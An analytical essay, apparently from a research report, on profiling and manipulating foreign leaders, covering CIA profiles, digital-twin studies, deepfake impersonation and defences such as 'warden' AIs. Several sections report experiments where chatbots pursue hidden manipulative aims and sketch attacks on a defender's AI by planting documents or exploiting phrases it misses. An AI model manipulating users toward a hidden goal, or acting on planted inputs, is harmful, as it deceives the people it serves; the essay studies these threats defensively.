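During the Second World War, the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a psychobiography for the American intelligence service, explaining Adolf Hitler's conduct by his life history and personality. According to *In Memoriam* (Tsao, 2021), it correctly predicted that Hitler would become more paranoid and vindictive as he lost the war, and that suicide was the most plausible outcome. Analysts have since asked whether other cornered autocrats would kill themselves, but few autocrats have done so.

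### The Camp David profiles

The best-known success of remote profiling came at the Camp David summit of September 1978, where President Jimmy Carter brought together Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Carter had told the CIA he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities" of both men. Jerrold Post, the psychiatrist who ran the CIA's profiling unit, described the unit's work in a secret article that the agency later declassified (Post, 1979, *Personality Profiles In Support Of The Camp David Summit*).

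The unit read secret reports and published material, but Post thought interviews with officials who had dealt with a leader were especially valuable. Officials recalled that Sadat hated detail and cared about his place in history, and that Henry Kissinger had often got past technical disputes by appealing to Sadat's long-term goals. Few American officials knew Begin, but in his memoirs he described arguing with his Soviet jailers about the finer points of their legal code. In its profiles, the unit warned Carter that Begin was becoming more rigid and suggested that Sadat's "Nobel Prize complex" could give negotiators leverage.

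Carter later said that after 13 days with Begin and Sadat he "wouldn't change a word". This is good evidence that he found the profiles useful, but he had read them before the summit and may have seen what he expected to see. The agreement also served both countries, since Egypt recovered the Sinai and Israel got peace with its strongest Arab neighbour. Begin did not give up the West Bank, which he regarded as part of the Jewish homeland.

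Nobody has published a success rate for the CIA's profiles, and some of their predictions are too vague to score. One study concluded that the Bolivian president René Barrientos would probably "burn himself out before his time". He died soon afterwards when his helicopter hit a power line, which matches the wording but is little evidence that the study described his psychology correctly. Tsao, who heads the CIA unit that now covers this work, writes that doubts about the validity of such assessments have persisted since Langer's day.

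### From a sentence to a score

Political scientists have tried to replace the psychiatrist's judgement with counting. Margaret Hermann's trait analysis scores leaders on seven traits, including distrust of others and need for power. To score "conceptual complexity", a coder counts words that allow for nuance, such as "possibly", and words that do not, such as "always". If 30 of the 50 words counted are of the first kind, the score is 60%. Hermann expects leaders with low scores to be less open to new information. She prefers to analyse unscripted interviews because other people often write leaders' speeches.

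Operational-code analysis studies a leader's beliefs about how politics works and which tactics succeed. Dyson and Parent (2018), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, applied it to more than a million words that Vladimir Putin spoke on foreign policy between 2000 and 2016. Their software finds verbs that describe someone acting on someone else and scores them from −3 for punishing to +3 for rewarding. In one of their examples, Putin's remark about Chechnya, "We are using force against the bandits, not the people," scores −3 because the subject is Putin's own side and the verb describes a punishment.

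The method scores how cooperative a leader's own strategy is by subtracting the share of hostile actions by the leader's side from the share of friendly ones. The Chechnya sentence alone would score −1, the most hostile possible. Across everything Putin said, about 83% of the actions he attributed to his own side were friendly and 17% were hostile, which gives a score of 0.66.

| Belief | Putin | Major-power leaders | "Rogue" leaders |
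|---|---|---|---|
| Others are friendly (−1 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Own strategy is cooperative (−1 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Own side controls events (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Willing to take risks (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Dyson and Parent concluded that Putin held broadly mainstream beliefs, except for extreme aggression towards terrorists and a preoccupation with control, and that he was more an opportunist than a strategist. A forecaster using this profile would have expected him to seize easy gains. That fits Crimea in 2014, which was already in the data, but it fits the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 much less well, unless Putin expected that to be easy too.

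The risk score can also mislead, because it rises when a leader keeps using the same kind of action. A leader who did nothing but appeal for peace would get the highest possible score. Leaders' beliefs can change too. An article in The Loop, a political science blog, compared the 2000–2016 profile with Putin's speeches of 21 and 23 February 2022. Any change that showed up only in those speeches would have given at most three days' warning of the invasion of Ukraine.

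Experts without a scoring system did no better. Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022) cite an anonymous survey of political analysts, taken less than a year before the invasion, in which only one predicted it. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* explains that many analysts judged an invasion unlikely because it would do Russia so much harm. They understood Russia's interests reasonably well but misjudged what Putin believed, and they underestimated the regime's growing appetite for risk and how badly it was processing information about Ukraine and the West.

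### Chatbots that imitate leaders

In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers (reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders*, 2025). The report gives no figures for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would. The closest public evidence on their accuracy comes from studies of "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person.

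Early results looked strong. Researchers built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the twins reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. A second project gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and reached 88% on a similar measure.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then tested the second set of twins on 164 new outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. It compared the twins with models given less information about each person.

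| What the model knew | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

On a question with a seven-point scale, a full twin would be off by 1.5 points on average, and a model given no information about the person would be off by 1.6. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The early figures were high partly because people answer many questions alike, so a model can do well by giving the typical answer.

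Later work has not solved the problem. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that digital twins can reproduce average results while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average. Newer models and richer information helped on some measures, but not reliably. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave older models Facebook users' posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. Neither including posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the answers, and the models often missed people with extreme personalities. These weaknesses matter for profiling leaders, because people who rise to the top of a state are unlikely to be average.

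Elected politicians seem easier to predict, mostly because of their parties. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members on 47 votes. The best model scored 0.793 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the majority vote scores 0.666. National party was the strongest predictor. Longer biographies did not help the larger models, and the best model almost never predicted an abstention. A head of government usually has no party line to follow on the decisions that matter most in a crisis.

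### Are leaders easier to model than other people?

A president's public record includes decades of speeches, interviews and decisions, far more material than any volunteer in these studies provided. An intelligence service can add intercepted calls, medical information and the recollections of people who have negotiated with the leader. No public study has tested a twin built from such material, so the weak results for volunteers may understate what a state could do.

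Speechwriters draft much of a leader's public record, and leaders use it to mislead rivals. A model trained on that record may imitate the public figure very well and still be wrong about what the leader would do in private. Rehearsal may affect crude measures less than expected, since Putin was only slightly more cooperative in prepared remarks than in answers to questions. But for a decision like his invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the record contains few similar choices for a model to learn from.

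Prediction is also only part of manipulation. Knowing that Sadat disliked detail helped Kissinger choose between two ways of making the same offer, but not work out what Sadat would accept. An AI profile that improved such choices a little would be useful to a diplomat in every meeting, even if it could never forecast a war.

### Getting to the leader

Direct talks are the most open route to influencing a leader. An AI could study the other leader beforehand and advise a negotiator during breaks, or in real time through an earpiece. At Camp David, when Begin was refusing an American letter on Jerusalem, Carter brought him signed photographs inscribed to each of Begin's grandchildren. Begin was visibly moved, and soon accepted a reworded letter. The gesture and the new wording probably both helped.

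Impersonation lets an attacker exploit the target's relationship with someone else. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. In June 2025 someone using an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, on the messaging app Signal. American officials said the attempt failed and was not very sophisticated.

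A better imitation would have lasted longer, but impostors have been more successful at getting information than at changing policy. In 2023 two Russian comedians, one posing as an African politician, got the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, to admit that there was "a lot of fatigue" over the war in Ukraine, but Italy went on supporting Ukraine. An order to give up territory would take days or weeks to carry out, and one call to the person being impersonated would expose the fraud. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a false message that delays a decision by an hour may be enough to do harm.

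Advisers already have the leader's trust, so recruiting or misleading one can influence the leader more than messages from outside. East Germany had a spy, Günter Guillaume, in Willy Brandt's office. Leaders sometimes make this easier by choosing who may speak to them. In 1978, Post's unit noticed that Sadat seemed unwilling to accept reports that his goals were in trouble, and that his inner circle was shrinking to people who supported his optimism. Good news would therefore have been the most effective way to mislead him.

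Influencing leaders through the media they follow takes less effort but gives less control. In October 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario ran an advertisement on American television in which Ronald Reagan criticised tariffs. Donald Trump responded by breaking off trade talks with Canada and announcing a further 10% tariff.

### Misleading the leader's AI

Many leaders now depend on AI indirectly, because their staff do. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open sources and answers questions about them (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had to move fast and could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). A Washington research centre used Pentagon money to test whether models such as ChatGPT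 and DeepSeek could help with questions of war and peace (Michigan Public, 2025, *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*).

An attacker could exploit this without ever contacting the leader. The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory*, an opinion article, argues that the gradual growth of certainty around manipulated inputs is a greater danger than the deception itself. An AI tool could add to that certainty by summarising a planted report without naming its source. If two later briefings repeat the summary, analysts may mistake one report for three independent ones, much as the Germans mistook Garbo's invented agents for separate sources.

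American agencies made a similar mistake without AI. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American agencies circulated about 100 reports based on his claims, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims at the United Nations. Curveball later admitted that he had lied. His story fitted what American officials already believed, and few of the people who read it knew how much depended on one man. An AI that traced every claim to its origin might have exposed that dependence, but one that only summarised the file would have made it harder to see.

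False certainty may also push a leader in a direction the attacker doesn't want. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, worries that AI advice could make leaders overconfident in a nuclear crisis, for example by persuading them that a first strike would destroy more of an enemy's forces than it would. Such overconfidence makes war more likely. To win without fighting, an attacker would instead have to make the leader too pessimistic, but generals and ministers have strong reasons to question advice that their side is bound to lose.

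### Would a leader give up a vital interest?

The closest historical case is Emil Hácha, president of what remained of Czechoslovakia after the Munich agreement. On the night of 14 March 1939, in Berlin, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, a German doctor revived him with an injection, and before dawn he signed his country over to German protection. The army did not resist. Persuasive skill played little part, since German troops were already crossing the border and the country had lost its main fortifications six months earlier.

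In Washington on 31 May 1990, under no such threat, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed with President George H. W. Bush that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which in practice meant NATO. Some of Gorbachev's advisers were openly dismayed, which shows that a leader can concede in conversation what his own officials consider vital. But Gorbachev had few good ways to refuse, because he badly needed Western loans, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had already fallen, and he did not want to hold East Germany by force.

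Both leaders had reasons to yield that did not depend on being fooled. Post held that leaders are most strongly driven to act when their psychological and political needs favor the same action, and a manipulator will achieve most by working with those needs. But history has no clear example of anyone using persuasion or deception alone to make a firmly resistant leader surrender. More realistically, an attacker might get a leader to distrust a loyal ally, dismiss a good general or wait another week. In 1954, for example, Jacobo Árbenz grounded his own air force because he no longer trusted his pilots. Errors like these can lose a war, but they don't usually remove the need to fight it.

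Other people can also block or undo a concession, as Ukrainians did after Viktor Yanukovych abandoned the agreement with the European Union. Hermann and Preston (2001) note that who decides often changes over time and from issue to issue, even within one government. An attacker who has spent years studying a president may find that parliament or the army makes the final decision.

Suppose a deception has a 30% chance of convincing any one person, including a ruler who decides alone. If it has to convince at least five of nine ministers who judge independently, it succeeds only about 10% of the time. But if all nine rely on the same AI briefing, and the briefing is wrong, the chance could rise back towards 30%. Shared AI advice could therefore give a cabinet some of the weaknesses of a dictatorship.

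Personalist dictators, who control policy and appointments and are hard to remove, look like the best targets. Their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news, so their false beliefs survive longer. But the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that they are more likely than other leaders to start military conflicts, which suggests that misleading them is a risky way to avoid a war. They also have good reason to resist concessions, since they may go to prison or die if they lose power. Some are hard to reach, such as Putin, who has said that he does not have a smartphone.

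Democratic leaders are more accessible, but they can leave office before an attacker has finished studying them. In May 1977, Post's unit was writing the first draft of its profile of Shimon Peres, who was expected to win Israel's election, when voters chose Begin.

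## Whether defensive AI would cancel the advantage

A leader could defend against a rival's AI by using another AI to read the rival's messages and point out the tricks in them. Voters could use one too. If both sides had equally good AI, their gains might cancel out and leave political warfare about as effective as it is now.

Research on competing arguments gives some support to the idea that defensive AI would cancel the advantage. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested how adults and students responded to arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of the arguments mattered more than how often people heard them, and equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. Many weak messages would therefore achieve little against one good answer. But a defender with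 a much weaker AI could not make up for it by answering more often.

Opposing messages also cancel out only if the same people hear both. A government can answer a television broadcast, but it may never learn what a chatbot told a voter in private. An AI adviser that monitors the conversation would solve that problem if it could spot the manipulation and warn the voter in time, and if the voter trusted it.

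### Warnings and disclosures

Researchers have measured how far several defences weaken AI persuasion or fake video.

| Defence | What researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that the speaker is an AI | Shift towards the AI's position (pp) | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the AI's aim and instructions | Shift towards the AI's position (pp) | 12.6 | 6.3 |
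| Warning that the AI is biased against one's party | Fall in belief in an economic error (0 to 4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Live notes on the AI's tactics and hidden aim | Shift towards the AI's position (pp) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Second AI that privately advises the user | People who chose what the manipulator wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Warning that a video is fake | Extra belief in a man's guilt (−3 to 3 scale) | 2.4 | 0.9 |

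The first two rows come from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which a chatbot argued with 1,500 British adults about policy. The AI label made no difference to persuasion, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for written messages. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, that requirement will do little to weaken persuasion.

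Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, halved its effect. But a covert foreign operator won't publish its instructions, so someone else would have to discover them.

General warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which warning people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade gave them some protection. By contrast, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that telling people an AI was prone to flattery lowered their opinion of it but had limited effect on whether they followed its advice. People seem to resist more when warned that someone is trying to change their minds than when warned that a system has flaws.

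DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether accusing a chatbot of political bias makes it less persuasive. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%). A milder version cut it by 23%, and a warning about bias in no particular direction had no detectable effect. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

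Notes that appear during a conversation have worked best. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw notes that named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the wording and explained what the AI might gain. Their beliefs moved 78% less than the others'. In about 40% of their messages, they continued the conversation without pushing back, so people may be able to discount advice without arguing against it.

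Inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative argument, and how to refute it, before they meet the real thing. An older review that Smith and colleagues cite estimated the effect of inoculation and forewarning at 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which would be roughly 8 to 9 points in an experiment like theirs. *Proactive Defense* (2025) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on AI that detects persuasion attacks and measures how well inoculation works. But the defender has to guess what is coming. In early March 2022, Ukrainian officials warned that Russia might release a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. One appeared two weeks later, and Zelensky dismissed it within hours. The fake was poor, however, so the episode is weak evidence of how a good one would have done.

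Knowing that a video is fake does not completely remove its influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe. A specific warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect on how guilty people thought he was. However, participants were judging a character in a fictional story and may have treated the video as a clue in a puzzle.

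The same experiment showed that false warnings can make people doubt a genuine video. Participants who saw the video with a false warning that it was a deepfake rated their belief in the man's guilt at 1.3 on average, compared with 2.2 among those who saw it with no warning. A government, or its enemy, could use such warnings to discredit real evidence.

### A second AI in the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could protect people from manipulation by another AI. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, after talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. For half the participants, a "warden" AI read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden more than halved the manipulator's success rate, although some people would have made the bad choice without any manipulation.

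The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. In simulations with AI systems playing the users, the manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one, and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. This is good news for a state whose AI is somewhat behind. But the models were all commercial ones on sale at the same time, and the gaps between them were far smaller than the one Amodei imagines between a "country of geniuses" and its rivals. The manipulators also had no chance to practise against the warden, whereas a state with a copy of it could.

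Wardens also raise false alarms. When the first AI was honest, adding a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the user.

Whether a warden is worth using depends on how many conversations are hostile. If one in a hundred is, then in every 1,000 conversations the warden prevents 3.5 manipulated decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. The two numbers are equal when about one conversation in five is hostile. A warden therefore suits a foreign minister dealing with a rival's envoys much better than it suits a citizen asking about recipes and tax forms, unless a single successful manipulation would do far more harm than many spoiled decisions.

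### Correcting beliefs afterwards

AI can also repair some of the damage after a false story has spread. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Esther Boissin and colleagues later found that such conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human. AI replies to hostile posts online can be more persuasive when they are tailored to the exchange, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026).

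In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could weaken it. A further conversation that corrected the false claims undid the change. This suggests that defensive AI could cancel the effect, but only for people who have the second conversation. Someone who has come to distrust their government is unlikely to ask its chatbot for a correction.

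Honesty may help the defender less than one would hope, since true and false claims were about equally persuasive in the laboratory contests with debaters. The truth helps more when there is time to check, because a real event leaves witnesses and records that anyone can find, and a liar has to keep inventing them.

The ability to verify claims also matters in contests between AI systems. In the *Verification Required* (2026) experiments, one model tried to persuade another, which could pay to verify the persuader's claims. The persuader gained when claims were harder to verify. Models that were good at persuading also tended to be bad at judging what they were told, so a state with the best persuader would not necessarily have the best adviser. Leaders most need help judging claims about a rival's secret intentions, which are among the hardest to verify.

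### Taking away the attacker's tools and channels

AI companies can refuse harmful requests and ban the people who make them. This makes attacks harder, but operators divide their work among several companies' models. The companies report how many accounts they ban, but not how much persuasion they prevent. These safeguards offer no protection when the attacker runs a model on its own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that extra training could produce highly persuasive systems outside any developer's safeguards, and in their study such training made even a model small enough to run on a laptop more persuasive. Safeguards therefore matter most while a few companies control the best models and those models are clearly better than the ones anyone can download.

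Social media companies can delete accounts and posts, but often only after most of the audience has seen them. Suppose half of the people who will ever see a false video see it in the first 12 hours, half of the rest in the next 12, and so on. If the company removes it after a day, 75% of its potential audience has already seen it, compared with 6% after an hour. AI could detect such a video within an hour. But finding out whether a stranger's accusation against a politician is true may still take a day, because someone has to reach the people involved.

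Provenance tools avoid some of this delay. A government can digitally sign its real statements so that broadcasters can reject a surrender speech that lacks a signature. A missing signature doesn't show whether a leaked recording or a witness's phone video is real, since nobody would expect either to have an official one. For private calls, the easiest defence is to hang up and ring back on a known number, and better AI doesn't help an impostor defeat this.

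A government can also close a channel, with uneven results. After the EU banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, Marcel Caesmann and colleagues studied posts on Twitter. The ban made posts by users who had interacted with the outlets less pro-Russian, but the effect disappeared within two weeks, partly because other accounts sharing Russian propaganda became more active. The audience of a banned outlet can easily turn to another one, but when a government blocks a whole network, users have to move elsewhere. Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017, and Yevgeniy Golovchenko found that activity there fell sharply, even among pro-Russian users, although they could have got round the block.

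### Who has the easier job

An attacker chooses the time, the target and the story, can lie, and can keep trying. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. One success might be enough if the aim is to delay a military order during an attack. Repeated attempts help less if the attacker has to keep a whole public or cabinet deceived for months, because one discovery may be enough to end the deception.

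The defender controls the institutions that turn a belief into a decision. It can require a second signature, a vote in parliament or a week's delay before any concession takes effect. Such rules work however skilled the persuader is, because they do not depend on recognising the manipulation. They also slow down good decisions, and a state under attack may have to decide in less than a week.

Even if defensive AI cancels an attacker's advantage in persuasion, the attacker can still succeed if it only wants confusion. Two AIs that bombard the public with equally good arguments could convince people that nobody can know the truth. Defences can add to this doubt. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people's trust in AI in general fell after they learned what the chatbot had been doing, whether or not they had seen the notes during the conversation. Such distrust could help a state that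 wants to paralyse a rival, but not one that wants the rival to sign an agreement.

### The defender's AI as a target

The more people rely on a defensive AI, the more an attacker gains by corrupting or discrediting it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants distrusted a ChatGPT that had been instructed to tell the truth, so the same 28% loss would apply to an honest defensive AI. The strongest accusation also reduced support for politicians using AI to research policy. An attacker who can't fool a minister's AI adviser might persuade the minister, or the opposition, that the adviser is biased. The attacker could do this with true facts, as the researchers did.

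Corrupting the adviser would be worse, because its user would be off guard. An attacker might bribe an engineer, plant documents for the AI to find, or learn which manipulative phrases it fails to notice.

Using several advisers would help if they fail in different ways. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the manipulator succeeded 46% as often with a warden as without one. Adding a second, equally good warden whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would lower the manipulator's success rate to about 14%, compared with 65% with no warden. If both wardens ran on the same model, the second would add very little. Governments that all bought their advisers from one supplier would tend to miss the same manipulation, and the supplier would have enormous influence.

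### Open and closed societies

Closed societies are harder to reach. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software to bypass Chinese censorship, and nearly half never used it. Those who did mostly ignored foreign news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read it, the students kept reading afterward and became more critical of their government. The censorship worked largely because few people looked for banned news. A persuasive AI that got past the censors might reach people with little practice in arguing about politics.

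An authoritarian government can also block an app or silence a newspaper overnight, and its own press will not expose its operations abroad. Democratic governments are more likely to be exposed at home. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine.

Foreign influence campaigns can enter open societies more easily, but many people there are free to say that a story is false. That freedom should help most when an attacker tries to deceive the country's leaders. A dictator's officials may be too frightened to correct a mistake, and a dictator's AI may also fail to correct it if its makers trained it to avoid unwelcome subjects. Democracies are therefore probably more exposed to campaigns aimed at the public, and dictatorships to deception aimed at the dictator, if an attacker can reach that person.

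### State defences and the rights objection

The United States has dismantled much of its official defence against foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, where the intelligence agencies had pooled their work on the subject. Officials accused some of these units of helping to censor Americans.

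Private companies can do part of this work. Graphika, for example, traced the Talarico video to a Russian group. But companies can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. Just before the 2024 election, American agencies attributed a fake video about illegal voting in Georgia to Russian actors within about a day.

Europe, by contrast, has expanded its defences against foreign disinformation. NATO set up a strategic communications centre in Riga in 2014, and the EU formed the East StratCom Task Force in 2015 to expose Russian disinformation (Lahmann, 2024, *AI in the age of distrust*). France created an agency called Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, and Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to pool such work. These bodies mostly detect, study and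 expose campaigns.

Some researchers want AI to do much more, including labelling or deleting posts and punishing the people who wrote them. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) argues that this would endanger the democracy it is meant to protect. To find foreign campaigns, a state system would have to process the data of many people uninvolved in them. It often could not tell a foreign lie from the same lie told by a citizen, and it would flag some legitimate speech. European human rights law does not let a state ban a statement merely because it is false. People who fear punishment for mistakes may also stop debating in public.

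They also argue that a state may restrict rights only when necessary, and that necessity is hard to show with so little evidence that foreign campaigns change behaviour. The precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious but uncertain danger, might justify some measures. They would let states intervene with AI tools only in a public crisis that a competent authority has formally declared.

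Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 weaken one part of this argument, because they suggest that AI persuasion is stronger than the modest effects Lahmann and colleagues cite. But harm to real electorates remains unproven, and proving it would not remove the objection to secret or automatic censorship. That objection is much weaker against a warden that citizens install on their own phones and can switch off, or against tools that protect only ministers and their staff.

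A further practical objection is that official warnings may backfire. In Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), Lahmann imagines a citizen who already dislikes the government getting an official alert that a story about vaccine dangers is Russian propaganda. The alert could easily strengthen the suspicion it was meant to remove. A warning from a newspaper, a church or an opposition politician may work better with that citizen, but a government can't order them to issue one in a crisis.

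### When a temporary lead would matter

Defence should usually succeed when the defender's AI is only somewhat behind, the attack takes weeks to work, and the decision can be delayed or reversed. Most attempts to change a country's foreign policy are like this. A government that leaves NATO, for example, has to give a year's notice, which gives opponents time to expose a fraud and voters or parliament time to react. Allies can also lend a weaker state their AI, though that state then depends on them. A defender that knows it is outmatched can switch to face-to-face meetings, paper records and decisions by several people who do not share an adviser.

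Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the strongest AI. A lead of a few months would matter most in a crisis that is over in days, especially if the attacker had soldiers ready to hold its gains, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. The advantage could also last after the lead ended if the attacker had used that lead to compromise the defender's own AI, because the defender would keep trusting the compromised AI's advice even after its other systems had caught up.

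The attacker would have to know that it was ahead. It could test its AI on volunteers and on copies of commercial models, but not on the rival's secret defences, and a failed attempt would show the rival what to look for. A cautious government might hold the AI in reserve, though expecting to lose its lead within months would give it a stronger reason to attack.

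## What international law forbids

A state with a temporary lead in AI may want to know whether it could lawfully use that lead against a rival. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, but no major treaty covers persuading or deceiving another country's voters and leaders. Lawyers mostly rely on the rule of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another on matters each is entitled to decide freely.

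### The two parts of non-intervention

Non-intervention is a rule of customary law, which binds all states because they generally observe it and accept it as law. The UN General Assembly restated the rule in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, under which no state may intervene in another's affairs "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever". The declaration also forbids states from financing or inciting subversion aimed at violently overthrowing another government.

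The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion. American support for the contras met both conditions. Nicaragua also complained that Washington had cut off aid, reduced its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court did not consider these a breach. Openly promising to lift sanctions if voters remove their leader, as the United States did in Yugoslavia in 2000, is therefore probably lawful too.

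Elections, alliances and treaties belong to the protected domain, so legal disputes about political warfare are mostly about coercion, which the Court did not define. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) describes coercion as an act "designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice". Experts invited by a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia wrote the manual, which governments often cite although it has no legal force. Most of the experts thought that coercion must be intentional but that the victim need not be aware of it, which matters for deception because a deceived leader usually isn't.

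### Is deception a form of coercion?

Lawyers disagree about whether a deceived state is more like someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint because they have no acceptable alternative, or someone who freely chooses to buy a forged painting based on false information.

In *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, Corn argues that covert deception on a strategic scale should count as unlawful because it takes away a state's free will. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 gives him some support, since it lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if the other side obtained it by fraud or by bribing a negotiator. A government tricked into signing away a province would therefore have a legal claim to get it back, though it might still have to remove the other side's troops. But the convention treats fraud differently from coercion. A treaty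 obtained by threatening force is void from the start, whereas a victim of fraud has to challenge the treaty.

The main objection to Corn's argument is that states constantly deceive one another. They bluff in negotiations, hide their weaknesses and plant flattering stories abroad. If every lie that changed a government's decision were coercion, much ordinary diplomacy would be illegal, and governments do not treat it that way. The objection is serious because customary law depends on what states do and accept. Limiting the rule to large covert deceptions would partly answer it, but states have not agreed on what counts as large.

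Governments also apply different tests for coercion. For some, an act is coercive only if it compels a state to behave in a way it otherwise would not. For others, taking away a state's control over a protected matter is enough, according to CCDCOE, the Estonian centre behind the manual. Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, took this wider view in 2022. Persuasion or propaganda alone is not coercion under either test, but the positions in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* show that governments disagree about when a campaign becomes coercive.

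| State | Position on influencing voters or opinion |
|---|---|
| Canada, Czechia | Persuasion and propaganda are not intervention |
| Denmark | Persuasion and criticism are not intervention |
| Norway | Persuasion is not intervention, but using hacked documents to alter an election result is |
| Germany | Disinformation may be intervention if it causes riots that disrupt an election, keeps many people from voting or badly erodes trust in the state |
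| Austria | Large disinformation campaigns may be intervention if their aim is to compel a state to change its behaviour |
| Costa Rica | Misleading voters about candidates, polls or the vote itself may be intervention |
| Iran (armed forces) | Sending mass messages to voters to affect a result is intervention |

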